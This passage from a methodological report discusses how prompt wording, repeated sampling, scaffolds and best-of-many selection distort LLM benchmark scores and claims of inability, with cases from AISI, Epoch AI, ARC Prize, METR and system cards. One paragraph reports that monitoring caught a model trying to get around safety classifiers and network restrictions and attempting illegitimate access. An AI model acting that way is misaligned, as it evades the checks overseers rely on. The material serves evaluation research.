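Messing measured these terms on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance in the mean score, and wording accounted for 2.7%. Running each question three times with one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using every question first and then adding wordings. With one wording and one run per question, the error stopped falling once every question had been used, and at large budgets it was about twice as high as with added wordings.

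The 2.7% share of variance due to wording depends on which wordings are included. Messing left out a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many responses to it were cut off. Including that wording and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

Using one fixed setup also makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, Messing replaced the people with a single judging model and a single wording of its instructions. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. More comparisons lowered that percentage, because the interval narrowed around the result for that one setup.

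Scaffolds can have the same effect, and Messing treats them as prompts. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Its published intervals reflect only reruns of those tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing allowed for differences between tasks and between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A small lead in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence of a lead in others, though the overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good.

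### Showing that a prompt usually works

Running each prompt once is the best design for estimating a mean success rate, but a poor one for testing a some–most claim, which says that some wording usually works. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random from a large pool, runs each once and gets 40 successes. Every prompt in the pool might work 40% of the time, in which case none usually works, or 40% of the prompts might always work and the rest never. Both pools give the same probability for every possible result of the test, so no analysis of the data could distinguish them.

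If the mean success rate across prompts is above one half, at least one prompt succeeds more than half the time. But the mean doesn't show which one, and a prompt that has succeeded once may still have a success rate well below one half.

Showing that a particular prompt usually works requires sampling it repeatedly. If its true success rate is 0.8, twenty samples have about an 80% chance of producing at least 15 successes, compared with only 2% if the rate is 0.5. An evaluator with 100 runs can therefore test about five prompts reasonably well, but five prompts provide little evidence about wordings in general.

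Using many prompts with many samples on each supports both kinds of claim but requires far more runs. Meincke and colleagues ran each question 100 times with each wording, so they could report results at several thresholds. One run per question would have given only a noisy estimate of mean accuracy. With the standard wording, GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 6.6 percentage points when a majority of runs had to be right for a question to count as correct, by 3.0 points when 90% had to be right, and by 0.5 points when all 100 did. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the estimates show how the choice of threshold can nearly erase a lead.

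An evaluator can save runs by deciding where to sample next as results come in. A prompt that has failed 12 times out of 12 needs little further testing against a success-rate threshold of one half, while one that has succeeded six times out of 12 needs more. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested this kind of allocation on four benchmarks, with tasks in place of prompts. The method kept returning to tasks whose success rates could still be on either side of the threshold. On three benchmarks, it had sampled every task at least once after an average of two runs per task. On the fourth, JailbreakBench, where the threshold was 0.95, this took an average of four. Because some tasks get many more runs than others, the average over all runs is no longer a fair estimate of the mean success rate, so the evaluator has to estimate each task's rate first and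 then average those rates.

### Picking the best of many prompts

Evaluators often try several prompts and report the one with the highest score. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a success rate of exactly one half and each gets ten samples. One prompt scores 8 or more with probability 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

On average, the highest-scoring of the 20 prompts scores 7.9 out of 10, although it is no more likely to work than the others. Anyone who saw only that result would think that this prompt works well over half the time.

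Messing gives a general formula for this inflation, E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ. Here K is the number of candidates, the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. For 20 candidates, the first factor is about 1.87. With ten samples per prompt and a success rate of one half, σ is 0.158, so the formula gives an inflation of 0.30, close to the exact value of 0.29. With 100 samples, the inflation is still about 0.09.

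If the prompts really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When the true rates and the noise are both roughly normal, the real share of a lead over the average prompt is

v / (v + w/K)

where v, w and K (here again the number of samples per prompt) are as in the calculation for 100 runs. Those values of v and w are consistent with a mean success rate of about one third. With ten samples on each of ten prompts, about half of the lead is real, so the winner would score about 0.65 on average but have a true rate of about 0.50. Five samples on each of 20 prompts would find an equally good prompt, but its score would be about 0.80. With one sample on each of 100 prompts, about a third of the prompts would tie at a perfect score, and one picked at random from among them would have an average true rate of 0.40. A search for a good prompt therefore works best between the two extremes.

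*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompt. In each round, a small Qwen model proposed several rewrites, and the software kept the one that scored highest on a set of selection tasks. The researchers compared the winner's lead on those tasks with its lead on tasks not used for selection. In nine settings, with between 8 and 256 selection tasks, the share of the lead that remained on the other tasks was about what a model of the noise predicted.

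The simplest remedy is to draw fresh samples on the winning prompt and report only those. In the example of 20 equal prompts, the fresh samples would succeed half the time on average, whatever the prompt scored before. An evaluator who can't draw more samples can set a stricter standard. With 20 prompts and ten samples each, the chance that at least one prompt scores 9 or more is 19%, so only requiring a perfect score keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. This correction works only if the evaluator counts every prompt tried, including those dropped early.

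Fresh samples are enough for a claim about the same task. If the claim is about a template and a kind of task, the evaluator needs held-out tasks that played no part in choosing the template. The template may have won because it suits the tasks used in the search, and a second run on those tasks would not reveal that. Under greedy decoding, a second run would mostly repeat the first. Using held-out tasks keeps the selection from biasing the final score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though choosing a prompt doesn't train the model.

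The staged search that Mizrahi and colleagues used for OpenAI's models removes only part of the bias. The ten finalists ran on tasks that the earlier stages hadn't used, so luck in those stages doesn't inflate their new scores. But picking the best finalist by its new score and reporting that score reintroduces a smaller bias of the same kind.

Setting tasks aside leaves fewer for the prompt search, so some methods rotate which tasks they set aside. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes SIREN, which repeatedly splits the tasks, selects a prompt on one part and scores it on the other. The paper compares SIREN with PromptEval, which estimates the scores of many prompts from a fraction of the possible runs. On mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, SIREN's estimates were between 0.03 and 0.09 percentage points too low. PromptEval's were more than 8 points too low with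 5% of the runs, and with many more runs they approached the apparent winner's inflated score. PromptEval is meant to estimate scores over a fixed set of prompts, so this doesn't count against it as a way to find a multi-prompt average.

Averaging over prompts also reduces the gain from reporting only the best score. Before the release of Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the top score. Messing estimated how much a developer would gain by reporting the best of 27 equally good variants. With one judging model and one wording of its instructions, the expected gain was 56 points on the Elo scale that the site uses to rate models. Averaging over five wordings and three judges reduced it to 32 points.

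## Claims of inability and the wording of published evaluations

Negating a capability claim changes its quantifiers. "Some prompt usually works" is false only if every prompt in the domain has a success rate below one half. An evaluator can establish the claim with one good prompt and enough samples, but to refute it she has to rule out every prompt in the domain, including those she didn't think of.

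| Claim | What its denial says |
|---|---|
| Some wording works if you retry it enough | Every prompt has p(x) < s |
| Some wording usually works | Every prompt has p(x) < ½ |
| Most wordings usually work | At least half of the prompts have p(x) < ½ |
| Any wording usually works | At least one prompt has p(x) < ½ |
| No wording ever fails | At least one prompt sometimes fails |

"The model cannot do this" could mean any of the five denials. The first is the strongest, because it denies the weakest claim, and the hardest to show. One failed run is enough to show the last. The evaluator who got five wrong answers to "What is 4,817 × 362?" had good evidence for the fourth denial but almost none for the second.

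### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose n independent samples on a prompt all fail. The formula that set s in the section on readings gives the highest success rate consistent with those failures at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n. This is 3% after 100 failures but 26% after ten, so ten failures are compatible with a prompt that works one time in four. Five failures are enough to reject a success rate of one half, so it takes only a few samples to support the claim that a particular prompt doesn't usually work. It takes far more to support the claim that the prompt would never work within a few hundred retries.

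The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the grading is correct. Ten runs that all hit the same broken tool provide little more evidence than one, and a checker that rejects correct answers can count any number of successful runs as failures.

### From one prompt to a whole domain

The bound applies only to whatever the evaluator sampled. If she ran one prompt 1,000 times, it limits that prompt's success rate. If she drew 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool and ran each once, it limits the pool's mean success rate to 0.3%. By the earlier bound for low means, up to 0.6% of the prompts could still usually work. In a pool of a million prompts, that is 6,000, and the best of them could work every time.

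A claim about a short, fixed list of prompts is easier to support. Suppose an evaluator tries ten wordings five times each and all 50 samples fail. She can report with 95% confidence that none of the ten usually works, without correcting for having tested ten prompts. If one of them did usually work, she would make this false report only if that prompt failed all five times, which has a probability of at most 1/32. Picking the best of many prompts does require a correction, because each extra prompt adds another chance of a good result by luck.

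Most claims of inability cover a set of prompts that nobody can list, such as all fair requests for the task, and skilled users don't choose from that set at random. The evidence for such a claim is therefore a failed search for a prompt that works, and its strength depends on how good the search was. An evaluator can test the search by running it on a similar task that the model can do only when given an unusual prompt. If the search misses that prompt, its failure on the original task is weak evidence that the model can't do it.

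### Rare successes at scale

A threshold of one half suits someone who needs the task done on the first try. For a harmful capability, the concern may be whether the model ever succeeds across everyone's use of it. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a million uses produce 100 successes on average, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Yet at that rate, there is about a 90% chance that all 1,000 runs in a test would fail.

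The chance of even one success in a million uses is below 5% only if the success rate is below about 1 in 20 million. Showing this by sampling alone would take about 58 million failures in a row. Few evaluators could run that many samples, so a claim of inability at this threshold needs other support.

The threshold shouldn't always be this low, because a rare success does harm only if it takes effect by itself, as a break-in to a network does, or if someone can tell it apart from the failures.

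In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the testing report issued with the model), Anthropic reports that monitoring of internal use caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts at illegitimate access. Together these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million, not counting any that the monitoring missed. This figure describes the model's behavior under its users' ordinary prompts, so it puts no limit on how the model might behave under other prompts.

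### Forecasting the highest success rate

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what a small test will miss. They define a query's elicitation probability as the rate at which it produces an unwanted behaviour, and they forecast three quantities for n queries.

| Quantity | Definition | Counterpart in this report |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest success rate among the n queries | Tests whether some prompt reaches a given rate |
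| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with a success rate above a threshold | G(t), the share of prompts at or above t |
| Aggregate risk | The chance of at least one success if each query gets one sample | pass@n with each prompt used once |

In their main experiments, each query was a request for instructions for making one of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, so all the queries about one substance were in effect prompts for a single task.

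Sampling can't measure very small success rates, because nearly every query would show zero successes. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly computed the probability of one specific harmful output from the model's token probabilities. They converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high. They then fit a straight line through these points and extended it to make the forecast.

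Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries reaches a success rate of 10⁻⁴ and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and a straight-line extrapolation shrinks it by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The forecast is 10^(−2.25), or about 0.006, for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10^(−1.69), or about 0.02, for the top 1 in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake here, and the method made them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

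A smaller experiment came closer to actual use. The researchers drew at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku on each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a telling keyword, a loose standard. They kept only substances for which no query in a test set of 100 had reached a success rate of one half. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about when some query in the larger set would exceed one half. The researchers were therefore predicting a some–most claim from a test in which no prompt worked most of the time.

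They also found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query has a high success rate, as with model B in the section on readings. Testing only for one reliably harmful prompt would miss this risk.

The forecasts are about more queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt their queries to the model's answers, and their largest deployment was a thousand times the size of the test. They note that optimising a prompt until it works, the alternative method, can find prompts too rare to come up in practice and can miss ones that matter. The forecast is probably better evidence than prompt optimisation for a claim about ordinary use, but finding nothing in random queries is weak evidence about what a determined expert could get from the model, however large the sample.

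### Three runs in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model finished the attack in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

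Three successes in k = 10 samples with AISI's setup show that the model can do this task, in the sense that some sample succeeds. They don't settle whether it usually succeeds, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 7% to 65%.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. It finished in six of ten attempts, for which the interval is 26% to 88%. If the two versions had the same success rate, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. These twenty runs alone don't show that the newer version was stronger, though AISI had other evidence that it was.

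AISI also wrote in April that Mythos Preview "could not complete" a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It added that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts. In May, the newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The two statements are compatible because they concern different versions. But the April statement described only a set of runs, and even ten failures would have left open a success rate as high as 26%.

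AISI concluded in April that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has network access. "At least" is the right qualifier for an ability shown by a few successes. AISI said it couldn't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which AISI had not simulated.

The May post also contains a good example of how to word a result. It concerns cyber tasks that resemble those in AISI's test suite and take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in AISI's setup with a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each task, would complete such tasks "80% of the time". This wording specifies the success rate, token budget, scaffold and task domain. It leaves unclear only whether "80% of the time" refers to tasks or to runs.

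The token limit matters most for failures. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. It did so on the sixth only when AISI removed the limit, so "cannot do it" was true of that task only under the limit.

### Two open problems or five

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to write a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

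Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. Counting every attempt, it solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 |

"Two of 68" counts the successes from one sample per task in one fixed setup. "Five of 68" counts the tasks on which at least one sample in at least one setup succeeded, in a search that cost over $220,000. Because a computer checks the proofs, one success settles a conjecture, so the second figure is the one that matters to mathematics. Comparing it with another model's score from single attempts would be unfair.

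The budget affects even the first figure. Astra's prices were not yet public, and the software had metered its spending at roughly half the real cost. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra also disproved problem 1 in the benchmark run, but they didn't count it because the true cost was $405. Under the budget Astra actually had, the score would have been three.

They divide $300 by the 3% success rate and get an expected cost of about $10,000 per solution. That estimate is reasonable for a first pass over a new list of similar problems, but not for repeated passes over this list, because Astra's successes are mostly on problems 74 and 126, and another pass would mostly solve those two again. Over all attempts, each of the five problems cost more than $44,000.

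The 172 failures are weaker evidence about any single conjecture than their number suggests. Three failures on a problem leave open a success rate of up to 63%. If the true success rate on a problem like 548 is one third, there is a 30% chance that three attempts all fail, so Astra may well be able to solve a few of the 56. Applying the 3/n rule to the pooled 172 attempts would be a mistake, because a problem is in the group only if every attempt on it failed.

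According to the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by someone as of October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI's results for Astra remain correct, but they would have been a poor basis for a claim about what AI in general couldn't solve.

Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies announce solved problems without saying how many they tried, which gives "a numerator without a denominator". An existence claim doesn't need the denominator, since a valid proof is valid however many attempts preceded it. The denominator is necessary for a success rate and also for a claim of inability, since the only evidence for inability is failed attempts.

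### One model under two scaffolds

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Under the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%. Under the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. (The scores compare the number of moves with a human baseline, so 62.7% is not a share of games won.)

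| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Mean of the six (calculated here) | 44.7% | 98.3% |

Both published figures are the best of six effort settings, and ARC Prize accurately calls 99.9% the "best observed score". The score hardly varies with effort under the Provider Adapter, so that result supports a claim about all six settings. Under the Standard harness, the best setting scores 18 points above the average.

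According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model does with the features its developer built for it. If "can" means that a model succeeds with at least one scaffold, Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter is the relevant figure. Ranking models requires a shared scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

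That 7.8% had also looked like evidence of inability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of it to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the history grew. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six with the new settings. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but a completed game refutes "no model can get past level one" regardless of who ran it. Rewording the prompts or drawing more samples in the old scaffold would not have tested for this, because every run shared the same obstacle.

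### What a 50% time horizon averages

METR, a research non-profit, reports how long a task can be before a model's predicted success rate falls to a given level, measuring length by how long a human expert takes. A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that the model always completes half of all two-hour tasks, or that it completes every two-hour task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the truth "somewhere in between". GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, its results divided roughly into thirds:

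| | Succeeds in all runs | Mixed | Fails in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks always | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Every task half the time, six runs each | 1.6% | 97% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |

METR normally runs each task six times, so "always" and "never" are approximate. A task with a 90% success rate has a 53% chance of six successes, and six failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 39%.

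Other agents' success rates vary more from task to task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made eight attempts at each of 128 tasks and succeeded in 19.5% of attempts. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have left about 18% unsolved, instead of 65%.

METR also publishes 80% time horizons, which look like separate evidence for a stricter claim. But METR (2026), in a note by one of the main researchers behind the measure, warns that they are not fully independent of the 50% figures. Both come from one fitted curve with two parameters, which can be written as

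P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls with length. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). If a model gets better at long tasks that it used to fail, the fitted curve can become flatter, and the 80% horizon can then fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

Extending the curve to stricter thresholds is riskier still. If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, the formula makes the 99% horizon about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or 40 seconds for GPT-5. METR says the present data can't support such an estimate. Such an estimate would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which agrees with the 3/n rule, since 300 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model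 could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The same note says that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate tasks of that length, because some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate. METR chooses and adjusts the scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, then measures the horizon on other tasks. This avoids the selection bias described in the previous section, and it means the result applies to a scaffold chosen to suit the model after a limited search.

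### Wording in system cards

Most published claims that a model can't do something dangerous appear in system cards, and the careful claims describe a search. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication that it can" develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. This is rightly weaker than "it cannot", but the sentence appears in the summary without a number of prompts or attempts, so readers can't tell from it how hard Anthropic looked.

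According to the same card, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. The word "treats" marks a decision about which safeguards to apply. Anthropic's reasons are that the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Observed weaknesses are better evidence of inability than a lack of success alone, because they suggest why other prompts would fail too. But they may still depend on the scaffold, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

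A refusal can also look like inability. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a variant with reduced safety training. The variant's failures are better evidence of inability than those of the released model, which might decline the task. The variant scored above Claude Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

Details of attempts and budgets are sometimes available and often decisive. *Section 6*, part of an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. The score was 92.1% with longer time limits and a corrected version of the tasks, so about half of the apparent failures disappeared when the conditions changed. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a correction issued six days after publication replaced "a 1M token limit"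 with "an unlimited token budget" for one test. The claim is now about unbounded rather than bounded effort, which makes any success in that test less impressive and any failure more significant.

Readers can just as easily overlook the number of attempts. The programmer Simon Willison cites an OpenAI figure of 99.2% for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, "within four attempts". If that means at least one success in four independent samples, it is a pass@4 score. By Jensen's inequality, the mean success rate on a single attempt could then be anything from 70%, if all the tasks are equally hard, to 99.2%, if the model always solves the same tasks and never solves the rest.
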